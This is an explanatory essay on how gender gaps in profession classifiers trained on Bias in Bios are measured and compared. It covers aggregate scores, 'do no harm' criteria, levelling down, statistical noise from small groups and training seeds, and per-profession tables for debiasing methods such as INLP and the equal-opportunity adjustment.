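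Within one paper, a single column of overall scores can show that a method failed at its main purpose, without the reader having to go through 28 rows. On Llama-3.2, four of the five existing methods in the comparison widened the overall gap, by 1.7 to 5.3 points.

Small differences in the score need more care. The table shows results for LEACE and the other two linear methods without retraining the classifier's last layer, which turns the representation into a profession. When Holstege and colleagues retrained that layer, LEACE reduced the score only from 14.24 to 13.13, and SAL moved from last place to first with 12.90. They report standard errors over three runs and call the three methods statistically indistinguishable after retraining. They also prove that if the last layer were retrained without any penalty on large weights, the three methods would give identical predictions and therefore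 identical gaps in every profession. A breakdown by profession would then not help in choosing among them.

In the tests on Llama-3.1 in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, two scores moved in opposite directions after Auto-Debias, a method that trains a language model further to reduce its bias. The plain difference between the true positive rates of women and men rose from 6.05 to 6.14 points, while the overall gap fell from 28.50 to 28.43. Both changes are under a tenth of a point, and the paper gives no margin of error for them, so Auto-Debias probably had no measurable effect. The scores conflict more clearly in the DDP results on Llama-3.2 described earlier, where the plain gap shrank and the overall gap grew by more than 3 points.

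For the full set of professions in Bias in Bios, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* and Holstege and colleagues report only summary numbers. Zhou and colleagues also plot each profession's gender gap against its share of women, for three settings of their method and for the classifier without debiasing. Three papers are too few to establish how common either practice is, but they show that researchers can report an overall score and still publish the details.

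### Whether the choice of score is a choice about fairness

Critics can object that a seemingly neutral formula depends on a view of what is fair. Han and colleagues themselves write that each choice in the calculation "implicitly encodes assumptions about the nature of fairness". In a plain average, narrowing a gap by one point counts the same in every profession. If the gaps are squared, the same change counts for more where the gap is larger. If the score is the largest gap, narrowing any other gap doesn't improve it. A score could also use the rate for the worst-served group instead of gaps, which Han and colleagues connect with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of improving the position of the worst off.

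Giving every profession the same weight is another such choice. The hospital from the first section, which wants to advertise to surgeons, has little reason to care about DJs and yoga teachers, but those professions contribute heavily to the overall gap. Han and colleagues accept this and recommend choosing a measure for each application in consultation with the people affected or with policymakers. The generalised mean can be weighted for that purpose.

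The ranking of methods also depends on the rule used to choose each method's setting. Han and colleagues compared INLP with three methods that train a classifier against a second model trained to detect the protected groups. They tried seven rules, such as choosing the most accurate version of each method, or the fairest version that loses no more than ten points of accuracy. They then measured how far each chosen version was from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness. Each of the four methods ranked first under at least one rule. INLP ranked first when they chose the most accurate version of each method and last when they chose the fairest.

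The fairest version of INLP had a perfect fairness score and an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up about 30% of that data, so the classifier probably labeled almost everyone a professor. It would then classify all the professors correctly and everyone else incorrectly, regardless of gender, so every gap would be zero. Even a firm supporter of judging methods by the overall gap therefore has to report accuracy next to it.

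Han and colleagues respond to the problem by aggregating further. They propose a single score for a method's whole range of settings, based on the area under the curve that relates accuracy to fairness. INLP came last with 39.8, and the other three methods scored between 43.6 and 44.5. With this score, researchers don't have to choose a setting, but the result still depends on how they measure fairness.

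Supporters of a single score can reply that people still make these choices without one. A manager who picks a method by reading 28 rows has also decided that some professions matter more than others, and may not be able to explain how. If the formula is public, critics can argue for a different exponent or different weights, and they can recalculate the ranking if the underlying figures are available. Han and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe the data, name the measure, and give a reason for each step of the aggregation. They also suggest publishing a table for each group that shows how often the classifier predicted each profession for people in each actual profession. For 28 professions and two genders, that is 1,568 numbers, far fewer than the classifier itself contains.

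The reply works only if researchers explain their choices, and recent papers often don't. Romanov and colleagues said they used the root mean square because they cared most about large gaps. Zhou and colleagues refer to its wide use, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* cites an earlier paper's choice of measures. Holstege and colleagues leave out the formula, so a critic would have to find out how they weighted the professions before challenging that choice.

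## The case for requiring that no profession or group be made worse

An overall score lets an improvement in one profession offset a loss in another, whatever weights it uses. The "do no harm" criteria of Zhu and colleagues limit such trade-offs by applying to each profession separately. They cover how often the classifier recognises women and men, as well as the difference between the two rates.

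### The criteria and how the four methods did

Under the basic version, a debiasing method passes in a profession if the gap shrinks and the gender with the lower true positive rate before debiasing doesn't lose. Under the stricter version, the other gender must not lose either. Write $w$ and $b$ for the rates of the worse-served and better-served gender before debiasing, and $w'$ and $b'$ for the same two genders' rates afterwards. The basic version requires

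$$w'\ge w \quad\text{and}\quad |b'-w'|<b-w,$$

and the stricter version adds $b'\ge b$. Together, the three conditions imply that $w'-w>b'-b\ge 0$, so the worse-served gender has to gain, and gain more than the other. The basic version is much weaker. A method can pass it by leaving the worse-served gender where it was and recognising fewer people of the other gender.

Zhu and colleagues call the worse-served gender the "protected group". In 15 of the 28 professions, including nurses, models and physicians, that group is men.

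The passes below come from comparing the published rates for each profession.

| Method | Passes the basic version | Passes the stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 8 of 28 (29%) | 0 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 13 of 28 (46%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 14 of 28 (50%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| INLP | 12 of 28 (43%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |

No method passed either version in more than half of the professions, and only augmentation reached half. Zhu and colleagues also weighted the professions by the number of people in them, and again no method got above 50%.

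These rates depend heavily on tiny changes. Zhu and colleagues write that the gap should shrink "substantially", but they count any decrease. With decoupled classifiers, the profession "model" passes because its gap narrowed by 0.02 points, and dentists fail the stricter version because the rate for women fell by 0.02 points. Professors are the largest profession, so they matter most when the count is by people. They pass with decoupled classifiers because their gap narrowed from 0.20 to 0.19 points. With augmentation, they fail because their gap widened from 0.20 to 0.25 points, even though the classifier recognised more professors of both genders.

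Every method also lowered the overall true positive rates for both women and men. The equal-opportunity adjustment lowered each rate by about seven points, and INLP lowered each by slightly less than two. The other two methods lowered them by less than 0.2 points, which is too little to show harm.

### Why a gain elsewhere may not make up for a loss

The moral argument for such criteria is that different professions contain different people, so a narrower gap in one profession does not help those in another. Under the equal-opportunity adjustment, the share of male surgeons whom the classifier correctly identified fell from 62.36% to 40.18%. A surgeon who no longer sees a hospital's job advertisement gains nothing from a narrower gap among people who work as models. The models did not benefit either, because their gap shrank by almost 12 points only as the rate fell more for women, from 81.35%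 to 65.86%, than for men, from 42.65% to 39.04%.

The adjustment narrowed the gender gap in 17 professions. In nine of them, it recognised fewer women and fewer men. In the other eight, it recognised more people of the worse-served gender and fewer of the better-served one. At least one gender did worse in every profession.

Philosophers call it levelling down when someone closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods do this by default. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses future cases more often among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a difference remains, they can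 equalize the rates of missed cases by also reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but the only effect of this second change on patients is that more white patients' cancers are missed.

Developers rarely make a group worse off deliberately. They usually set a method to equalise the groups' rates while keeping as many decisions correct as possible. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate solution is therefore to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they meet. Raising the lower rate all the way would mean changing decisions that are more certain and often correct. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that researchers tend to report only the difference between two rates, so readers can't tell which group was made worse off.

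Philosophers disagree about whether equality is good in itself. Strict egalitarians hold that it is, and can say that levelling down improves a situation in one respect even if it benefits nobody. Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they can still reject levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues point to Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. The US Supreme Court allowed the closure in 1971. It left White and Black residents equally without public pools, but still expressed contempt for the Black residents.

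Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some levelling down. Colleges that have long spent far more on men's sports than on women's may have to cut the men's budget if they cannot afford to raise the women's to match. Levelling down can also be a temporary protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry.

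### Is being recognised a scarce good?

The college example suggests that the argument is harder to apply to recruitment. Correctly warning one patient about cancer doesn't prevent another from being warned, but surgeons compete for the same jobs.

In the earlier example of 1,000 surgeons, 146 are women. At the rates that Zhu and colleagues report, the original classifier would find about 53 of the women and 533 of the men. After the equal-opportunity adjustment, it would find about 54 women and 343 men, so one more woman and about 190 fewer men would see the advertisement. If only the number of people reached matters, the adjustment does far more harm than good. But women's share of the surgeons found rises from 9.0% to 13.6%, close to their 14.6% share of the profession. If the hospital invites a fixed number of people from this list, each woman on it has a better chance of being invited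 than before.

So the men's loss could help some women. It wouldn't help the 63% of female surgeons whom the adjusted classifier still misses, and the hospital's list would be a third shorter. INLP seems better, since it raised the women's rate from 36.12% to 42.64% and lowered the men's by only four points. But it left a gap of 15.61 points, while the adjustment left 3.25, so anyone who compared only the gaps would choose the adjustment. The INLP figures are less certain, though, because the rates for both genders varied by about nine points between runs.

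### Guarantees that each group would accept

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, start from medical ethics, which tells doctors to do the best they can and to do no harm. They apply this to decoupled classifiers, and allow a program to use a sensitive attribute such as gender only if each group benefits. They express this as two guarantees. Let $R_z(h)$ be the error rate of classifier $h$ on new people from group $z$, let $h_z$ be the classifier assigned to that group, and let $h_0$ be a single classifier trained on everyone without the attribute. Then

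$$R_z(h_z)\le R_z(h_0)\quad\text{and}\quad R_z(h_z)\le R_z(h_{z'})\ \text{ for every other group } z'.$$

The first guarantee, rationality, means that no group would do better with the common classifier. The second, envy-freeness, means that no group would do better with another group's classifier. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), which continues this line of work, describes the idea as a choice between models in which a majority of each group would keep the one assigned to them.

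Ustun and colleagues construct an example to show that requiring equal accuracy can leave every group with more errors than necessary. In two groups of almost the same size, the same features point to opposite answers. A shared classifier learns the pattern of the slightly larger group, so it is wrong about 33% of that group and 67% of the other. Requiring equal accuracy would bring both error rates to 50%. Separate classifiers also give the groups equal error rates, but at 33%, so everyone would prefer them to the 50% solution.

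They then tested a procedure that separates groups only where this appears safe, using five data sets on income, repeat offending, sleep apnoea and lung cancer. They detected no broken guarantee for any group in the test data. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank on three data sets and grew on two. A procedure can therefore avoid harming any group and still widen the gap, which is why Zhu and colleagues need a separate condition that the gap must shrink.

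The guarantees also cover only a group's total error rate, not its error rate in each profession, so women as a group could prefer their classifier even if it correctly identifies fewer female surgeons. Zhu and colleagues do not mention using the accompanying safety checks for their decoupled classifiers. In their experiment, results got worse for the worse-served gender in 14 of the 28 professions, though mostly by less than a point.

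Ustun and colleagues write that equality between groups is an appropriate notion of fairness for hiring, where unequal treatment may amount to wrongful discrimination. They do not extend their argument for the do-no-harm rule to recruitment. Defending that rule for profession classifiers therefore requires a further argument, for instance that the program only distributes job advertisements and can show them to everyone qualified.

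### A gap that closed because errors rose

Medicine, where the do-no-harm argument fits most naturally, also has a recent example of the problem. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues used records of 366,825 outpatient treatments for opioid addiction to predict which patients would drop out early. Clinics could use such predictions to decide whom to call or counsel.

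One of their models wrongly flagged 65.12% of the Black patients who did not drop out and 35.45% of the white patients who did not. After the researchers set a separate decision threshold for each group, this error rate fell to 57.45% for Black patients and rose to 57.19% for white patients. The gap almost disappeared, but about three quarters of the reduction came from wrongly flagging more white patients.

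With another model and another method, the false alarm rate rose from 31.16% to 49.56% for non-Hispanic patients and from 42.25% to 56.97% for Hispanic patients, while the gap between the two groups shrank from about 11 points to about 7.

These changes also had some benefits. In the first case, the model flagged more of the white patients who dropped out, 75.10% instead of 57.18%, though it flagged fewer of the Black patients who did, 75.01% instead of 82.09%. In the second, it flagged more of the patients who dropped out in both groups. A clinic with plenty of counsellors might welcome the extra flags, but a clinic with few would waste much of their time. Neither clinic can judge from the false-alarm gap alone whether the change is an improvement.

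### Nurses and architects

Two professions in Zhu and colleagues' experiment show why readers need to consider the size of the gap together with the level of the two rates. The table also includes a second result for nurses and one for physicians for comparison.

| Profession and method | Women found (%) | Men found (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, equal-opportunity adjustment | 80.54 → 69.91 | 70.42 → 69.90 | 10.12 → 0.15 |
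| Nurses, augmentation | 80.54 → 80.78 | 70.42 → 71.48 | 10.12 → 9.00 |
| Architects, INLP | 57.79 → 64.94 | 55.91 → 58.40 | 1.89 → 6.55 |
| Physicians, INLP | 95.20 → 94.79 | 78.45 → 74.57 | 16.75 → 20.22 |

The equal-opportunity adjustment closed the gap for nurses because the classifier found ten fewer of every hundred female nurses. It also found male nurses, whom the method was supposed to help, slightly less often, by half a percentage point. The last column shows only the change in the gap, not these losses. Augmentation closed only about a tenth of the gap, but it helped the classifier find more nurses of both genders.

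For architects, by contrast, INLP more than tripled the gap, but the classifier found more architects of both genders. Women and men who are architects both have a better chance of seeing job advertisements under INLP. Both architects and physicians would be counted as worsened professions, even though among physicians the men lost almost four points and the women lost a little.

For architects, the separate rates for men and women are less certain than the gap between them. Across the five runs, the men's rate under INLP had a standard deviation of about ten points, so their average gain of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. The gap varied much less because the two rates tended to rise and fall together.

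Even if the gains are real, INLP meets only one of the two conditions for architects, because neither gender lost but the gap widened. Whether the wider gap should count against it depends again on competition. If employers pick from a limited list of architects, men make up a smaller part of that list than before, and a male architect may be worse off even though the classifier recognises him more often. If recognition benefits each person separately, it is hard to name anyone with a complaint, and the wider gap is a better reason to look for further gains for men than to return to the original classifier.

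### Would a veto block every improvement?

A rule that rejects any method that makes even one profession worse would exclude all four methods, as would the ban on wider gaps discussed earlier. All four fail the basic version for six professions: architect, filmmaker, journalist, physician, software engineer and teacher.

Rejecting a debiasing method because it makes one group worse off can harm other groups. If the hospital rejects INLP because it does worse on male physicians, the hospital keeps a classifier that finds 62% of female comedians instead of 71%, and 6% of male paralegals instead of 18%. The rule also treats people as entitled to the original classifier's rates. Those rates came from whatever biographies happened to be on the web, and a group may have been better served only because the training data contained more of its members.

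Zhu and colleagues describe their criteria as an "entry test" rather than an absolute veto. They ask that a method pass in a high proportion of professions before anyone considers its other merits. They also concede that decoupled classifiers, which did best in their assessment, barely reduced the gaps. Passing the test can't be enough, because a method that changes almost nothing also does little harm.

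One way to soften the rule is to tolerate small losses. The table shows how many professions had any loss for the worse-served gender, and how many had a loss of more than two points. The last column gives the lowest of the 56 true positive rates (one for each gender in each profession).

| Method | Any loss | Loss above 2 points | Lowest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | | | 6.45 |
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 18 | 16 | 11.66 |
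| Decoupled classifiers | 14 | 1 | 6.45 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 10 | 1 | 11.94 |
| INLP | 15 | 7 | 18.39 |

If losses of up to two points are allowed, augmentation fails only for architects, where the loss for men exceeds the limit by just 0.12 points. The equal-opportunity adjustment still fails in 16 professions. Allowing small losses therefore separates the methods much more clearly than banning any loss. But the limit is arbitrary, and a developer who chose it after seeing the results could set it so that a favourite method passes.

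Ustun and colleagues use a statistical test instead of a fixed limit. They assume that each group prefers its assigned classifier, and discard a set of classifiers only if held-out data provide enough evidence that some group would be better off with a different classifier. This prevents trivial losses from blocking a change, but it protects small groups least, because even a serious loss to them may not be statistically detectable. They mention that the test could instead require evidence of benefit before separating the groups.

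Another option is to protect only those whom the classifier serves worst. Ustun and colleagues allow the goal of making the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a related rule, which sets a minimum rate that every group must reach. This rule removes the incentive to level down, because lowering the better-served group's rate brings nobody closer to the minimum. They tested it on a standard data set for predicting incomes, where the classifier made positive decisions about women less often than about men. As they raised the minimum, the women's rate rose to meet the men's, which didn't fall. For the same degree of equality, this rule usually reduces accuracy more than the standard approach does.

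INLP does best of the four methods when they are judged by the lowest rate for any group. Male paralegals had the lowest rate under the original classifier, and INLP nearly tripled it. The equal-opportunity adjustment raised their rate further, to 24.19%, but cut the rate for female paralegals from 35.29% to 11.66%, making them the worst-served group. Judging methods by the lowest rate can make the result depend on very few people. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 62 male paralegals, of whom the original classifier found four.

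Developers could also use different methods for different professions, such as augmentation for nurses and INLP for chiropractors. In 22 of the 28 professions, at least one of the four methods meets the basic version of the requirement, and in 12, at least one meets the stricter version.

A developer can't send nurses to one method and chiropractors to another, because nobody knows a person's profession before the classifier has guessed it. The hospital has an easier task, because it only needs to know who is a surgeon. It could choose whichever method works best for surgeons and ignore that method's results for DJs. It would still have to check its choice on new biographies, since the best of four results on the same test data is likely to be partly due to luck.

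## The case for treating many profession-level changes as noise

Repeating an experiment without changing anything usually produces slightly different gaps. If a debiasing method had no effect, each profession's gap would still be about equally likely to come out a little larger or a little smaller the second time, so around 14 of the 28 professions would look worse. Zhu and colleagues counted 11 for three of their methods. It makes sense to check which changes are larger than chance would produce before treating these professions as harmed.

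### Comparing the count with a coin toss

The sign test looks only at whether each gap grew or shrank. If every profession has an even chance of getting worse, independently of the others, the probability that at most $k$ of the 28 get worse is

$$P(X\le k)=\frac{1}{2^{28}}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{28}{i}.$$

For $k=11$ the probability is 0.17, so a method with no effect would do at least this well about one time in six. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that the equal-opportunity adjustment, decoupled classifiers or augmentation narrowed the gap in most professions. For INLP, where $k=4$, the probability is about 0.0001. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that result, although part of the improvement may come from BERT.

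The professions are not independent, because a classifier gives each person exactly one. If it labels more people as physicians, it must label fewer as something else, perhaps surgeons. If the 28 professions formed 14 pairs that always got better or worse together, for example, the probability of 11 or fewer would rise only to 0.21, but the probability of 4 or fewer would rise from 0.0001 to 0.006. INLP's result would still be unlikely to occur by chance, but much less unlikely than the simple test suggests.

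The test also doesn't account for how much a gap grew. It gives the same result for decoupled classifiers, where no gap grew by more than 1.7 points, and for the equal-opportunity adjustment, where the gap for psychologists grew by 22 points. To tell these cases apart, we need to estimate how much a gap can change by chance alone.

### How far a few people can move a gap

Some of the error comes from which people happen to be in the test data. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) lists 136 female rappers and 1,271 male rappers in the whole of Bias in Bios. De-Arteaga and colleagues set aside a quarter of the biographies for testing, which would include about 34 of the female rappers and 318 of the male ones.

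The standard error of a gap is the typical distance between the measured gap and the one we would find with an unlimited supply of similar biographies. With $n_w$ women and $n_m$ men in the test data, and true positive rates $t_w$ and $t_m$, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{t_w(1-t_w)}{n_w}+\frac{t_m(1-t_m)}{n_m}}.$$

Without debiasing, Zhu and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 68.48% of the female rappers and 84.07% of the male ones. The standard error of that 15.59-point gap is 8.2 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of women, and the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 32 points. The test data include many more professors, roughly 13,300 women and 16,200 men, so the standard error of their gap is only 0.4 points.

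The number of female rappers may have been smaller still. After each of the four methods, the published rate for these women is consistent with a test set of 23 women. For example, 58.26% is 67 correct answers out of 115, the total from five runs with 23 women each. With a test set that small, the standard error would be 9.9 points, and classifying one woman differently would change the gap by more than 4 points.

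This matters most for decoupled classifiers, because their small reduction in the overall gap depended entirely on rappers. The rate for female rappers rose from 68.48% to 73.04%, which is about one more woman out of 23. If the classifier had missed her, the overall gap would have risen slightly instead of falling. Augmentation narrowed the gap for rappers far more, but that change also amounts to only about three women.

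If the same people are in the test data each time, averaging over five runs reduces only the error from randomness in training, not the error from which people were sampled.

### Errors make disparities look larger

An overall score is steadier than a single gap, but random errors also push it upwards. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a classifier's performance varies across groups, including the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. In their simulations, all six were too high on average. This happens because measured accuracies differ a little by chance even when a classifier is equally accurate for every group, and any measure of spread counts those differences as disparity.

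For the variance, they derive the size of the error exactly. Let $Y_k$ be the measured performance for group $k$ and $\sigma_k$ its standard error. To get the measured variance, $V_{\text{measured}}$, take each group's distance from the average of all $K$ groups, add up the squares and divide by $K-1$. On average, the result is too high by the mean of the squared standard errors:

$$\text{average of }V_{\text{measured}}=V_{\text{true}}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_K^2}{K}.$$

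The correction is to subtract an estimate of the extra term:

$$V_{\text{corrected}}=V_{\text{measured}}-\frac{\hat{\sigma}_1^2+\dots+\hat{\sigma}_K^2}{K},\qquad \hat{\sigma}_k^2=\frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of people in the group. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people each and a classifier that is right 80% of the time for every group. The extra term is $0.8\times0.2/50=0.0032$, so the groups would appear to differ with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points when there is no real difference.

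Bootstrapping, a common way to get a margin of error, makes the problem worse. Researchers draw new samples from their own test data many times and see how much the result varies, but each draw adds sampling error to the error already in the data. In the simulation with equal groups, none of the 95% intervals for either the uncorrected or the corrected variance contained the true value. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap sample, and the resulting intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

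They also tried this on a classifier that predicts incomes from 1994 US census records. The uncorrected intervals indicated that its true positive rate differed between racial groups and between age groups. With the double correction, the intervals for both differences included zero.

Similar algebra applies to the overall gap, which Lum and colleagues did not analyse. On average, the square of a measured gap equals the square of the true gap plus the square of the measured gap's standard error. We can estimate the total for Zhu and colleagues' experiment from the counts in *Balancing the Scales*, assuming that a quarter of each group was in the test data.

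| | Sum of squared gaps | Part due to sampling error | Overall gap, uncorrected | Overall gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 6,878 | about 406 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 3,911 | about 438 | 11.8 | 11.1 |

Sampling error inflates the scores before and after debiasing by a similar amount, so it doesn't explain the drop. But it affects some professions far more than others. Rappers, DJs, yoga teachers, interior designers and dietitians make up less than 3% of the biographies but account for about 60% of the sampling error before debiasing.

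Zhu and colleagues seem to have averaged the absolute gaps from the five runs, which also changes the count of worsened professions. A gap that varies around zero is then published as well above zero. For painters after the equal-opportunity adjustment, the gaps must have added up to about 7.2 points in the runs that favoured women and about 5 in those that favoured men.

Painters and three other cases count as worsened by the published gaps, but would count as improved if we compared the average rates.

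| Profession and method | Gap before | Published gap after | Difference between average rates after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter, equal-opportunity adjustment | 1.92 | 2.45 | 0.43 |
| Poet, equal-opportunity adjustment | 1.52 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Professor, INLP | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Professor, augmentation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

With nine worsened professions instead of eleven, the sign test for the equal-opportunity adjustment gives a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.17. Many researchers treat 0.05 as the threshold for statistical significance, so the conclusion depends on a choice about averaging that the paper does not discuss.

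Both choices have some merit. An employer will use one trained classifier, not the average of five, so the typical absolute gap fairly describes what the employer will get. But it can't show that the method systematically favours one gender, and it makes a method look worse if its results vary more from run to run.

### Differences between training runs

INLP's results vary far more between runs than those of the other methods. The standard deviation of the rate for male nurses was 0.4 points without debiasing and 13.3 under INLP. For female painters, it rose from 0.1 to 13.6. The gaps varied less than the rates, but still much more than they did without debiasing.

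This makes the widening doubtful for most of the professions whose gaps grew after INLP. The standard error of an average over five runs is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt5$. Combining the standard errors from before and after debiasing gives the following.

| Worsened under INLP | Increase in gap (points) | Standard error from run-to-run variation | Increase divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
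| Architect | 4.66 | 1.70 | 2.7 |
| Physician | 3.47 | 1.99 | 1.7 |
| Professor | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| Dentist | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

With so few runs, a value in the last column has to reach about 2.7 to meet the usual 5% threshold, and only the value for architects barely does. Zhu and colleagues tested the overall figures for significance, but for individual professions they published only the standard deviations.

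*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) traces most of this kind of variation to the order of the training examples. The researchers trained the same small neural network 50 times on US census data. The disparity between women and men varied widely from run to run, while overall performance hardly changed. When they kept the order of the examples fixed and varied only the network's starting values, most of the variation in the disparity disappeared. The order matters because each update changes the network's predictions slightly, and predictions for under-represented groups change most easily.

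The variation persisted when Ganesh and colleagues added any of three debiasing methods. They also cite earlier work on clinical texts, where the apparent benefits of debiasing were no longer statistically significant once researchers accounted for this randomness.

Such instability is likely for female rappers. The training portion of Bias in Bios contains 88 of them, compared with 34,618 female professors, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022). However, Zhu and colleagues used logistic regression, which is usually more stable than a neural network. Without debiasing, the standard deviation of the gap was largest for rappers, at 2.3 points.

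Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, used Bias in Bios to study the effect of sample size. They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies) and trained a separate model on each of the 200 samples. Every sample kept the original proportions of women and men in each profession. Each model was a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on 70% of its sample and tested on the other 30%.

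In most of the samples with 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, the model recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, but in some the gap went the other way. Someone who had only one of the reversed samples could conclude that the model discriminates against men. A sample of 10,000 contains 51 female surgeons, of whom only about 15 would be in the test portion. The models labelled 41 people in the test data as surgeons at the smallest sample size and 903 at the largest.

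The variance of the gaps grew in most professions as the samples shrank. But Jourdan and colleagues could make this comparison for only 13 of the 28 professions, because for each of the other 15, at least one sample had no predictions for one of the genders. Even with 120,000 biographies, they left paralegals, DJs and rappers out of their table of average gaps because the models predicted these professions too rarely.

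These results do not show that gaps in the full data set are equally unstable, because the small samples have far fewer biographies. The samples also differ in both training and test data, so the spread includes error from both. For the smallest professions, though, the full data set isn't much better. Its test portion has about 34 female rappers, only about twice the number of female surgeons in the test portion of a 10,000-biography sample.

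The amount of noise also depends on the system. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) retrained a speech recognition model with six random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. They compared the effect of changing the seed with the effect of deliberately changing how strongly the model compresses the audio. When the training data was 460 hours of speech, the seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 combinations of a speaker characteristic and a fairness measure. When it was 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had the larger effect in only 6.

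They also found that the usual margin of error can be much too small. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 points over the six seeds, but the 95% interval from resampling a single run's test recordings was only 1.76 points wide. A researcher who trains a model once and calculates a careful standard error from the test data would miss most of that uncertainty.

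### An audit that measured its own noise

The most direct check is to repeat the procedure with another random seed and no debiasing, and see how often the same kind of harm appears. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used this rerun baseline for a similar problem: an audit may find that a method narrowed the gap between racial groups, or between women and men, even though it made things worse for some combination of race and sex.

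Tomar used US census data to predict four things about people, such as their income and whether they had a job. For each task, he divided the data into training and test portions in 28 ways and used five random seeds for each division, giving 560 combinations. In each, he compared an ordinary classifier with four debiasing methods, then repeated the comparison with some or all of the race and sex labels hidden from the methods.

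He looked only at cases in which a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point. He called such a case a hidden regression if at least one of two things also happened:

- The corresponding gap between combined race-and-sex groups widened by at least one point.
- Accuracy for the worst-served combined group fell by at least half a point.

Hidden regressions are common even without debiasing. When Tomar compared pairs of ordinary classifiers that differed only in the random seed, 55.0% of the apparent improvements were hidden regressions. By the same rules, 69.9% of the 31,154 apparent improvements after debiasing were hidden regressions. Because so many occur without debiasing, the 69.9% figure alone does not show that debiasing usually harms someone.

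The baseline is high because the rule checks two figures, and either can get worse by chance. The worst-served group is also often small, so its accuracy is hard to measure. Without the rerun, a reader might have assumed the baseline was zero.

Nearly all of the excess came from one method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group so that the groups have similar true positive and false positive rates. It is closely related to the equal-opportunity adjustment. Its rate of hidden regressions was 94.2%, compared with 46.9% for the other three methods together, which was below the baseline.

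Even the 94.2% rate should be interpreted with care, because the threshold method lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, and Tomar's own rule for choosing a method excludes any that loses more than one point. Only 256 of the threshold method's 15,147 improvements met that condition. Among these, the rate was 61.7%, with a 95% interval from 53.5% to 70.1%, which includes the baseline of 55.0%. An auditor who followed the rule would therefore have no clear evidence that the method does more hidden harm than a rerun.

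For Bias in Bios, the same rule would exclude the equal-opportunity adjustment, which lost seven points of accuracy, and INLP, which lost 1.75. That would leave decoupled classifiers and augmentation. Each widened the gap in 11 professions, but by less than two points in every case.

This argument has limits. With only 256 cases, the interval is also compatible with a rate well above the baseline. The baseline is probably too high for this purpose, because changing the seed also changed which people were in the data. Tomar names this as a limitation and notes that a rerun on the same people would vary less. When he replaced ordinary accuracy with a version that gives positive and negative cases equal weight, the threshold method still had a rate of 74.6% against a baseline of 50.2%, though without the accuracy filter.

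### Changes too large to be noise

Critics of debiasing methods can accept all of this and still point to the result for psychologists. The table applies the standard error formula to the 11 professions whose gaps widened under the equal-opportunity adjustment. The shift is the size of the change in the women's-minus-men's difference, so it is larger than the increase in the size of the gap when the gap reversed direction. Each count of people is a quarter of the count in *Balancing the Scales*.

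| Profession | Women and men tested (approx.) | Shift (points) | Standard error | Shift divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 2,846 and 1,728 | 28.4 | 2.0 | 13.9 |
| Physician | 4,895 and 4,747 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Software engineer | 272 and 1,454 | 25.2 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Pastor | 152 and 481 | 24.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Architect | 600 and 1,929 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Professor | 13,323 and 16,205 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
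| Dentist | 1,288 and 2,332 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Poet | 860 and 893 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Rapper | 34 and 318 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 0.6 |
| Painter | 886 and 1,048 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Composer | 230 and 1,171 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

With 28 professions, one or two changes would exceed two standard errors by chance. A threshold that allows for this is about 3.1 standard errors, and the first six professions all exceed it, even if we add the variation between runs. So noise is a good explanation for about half of the professions that worsened under this method, but a very poor one for the rest, including nearly all of the large changes.

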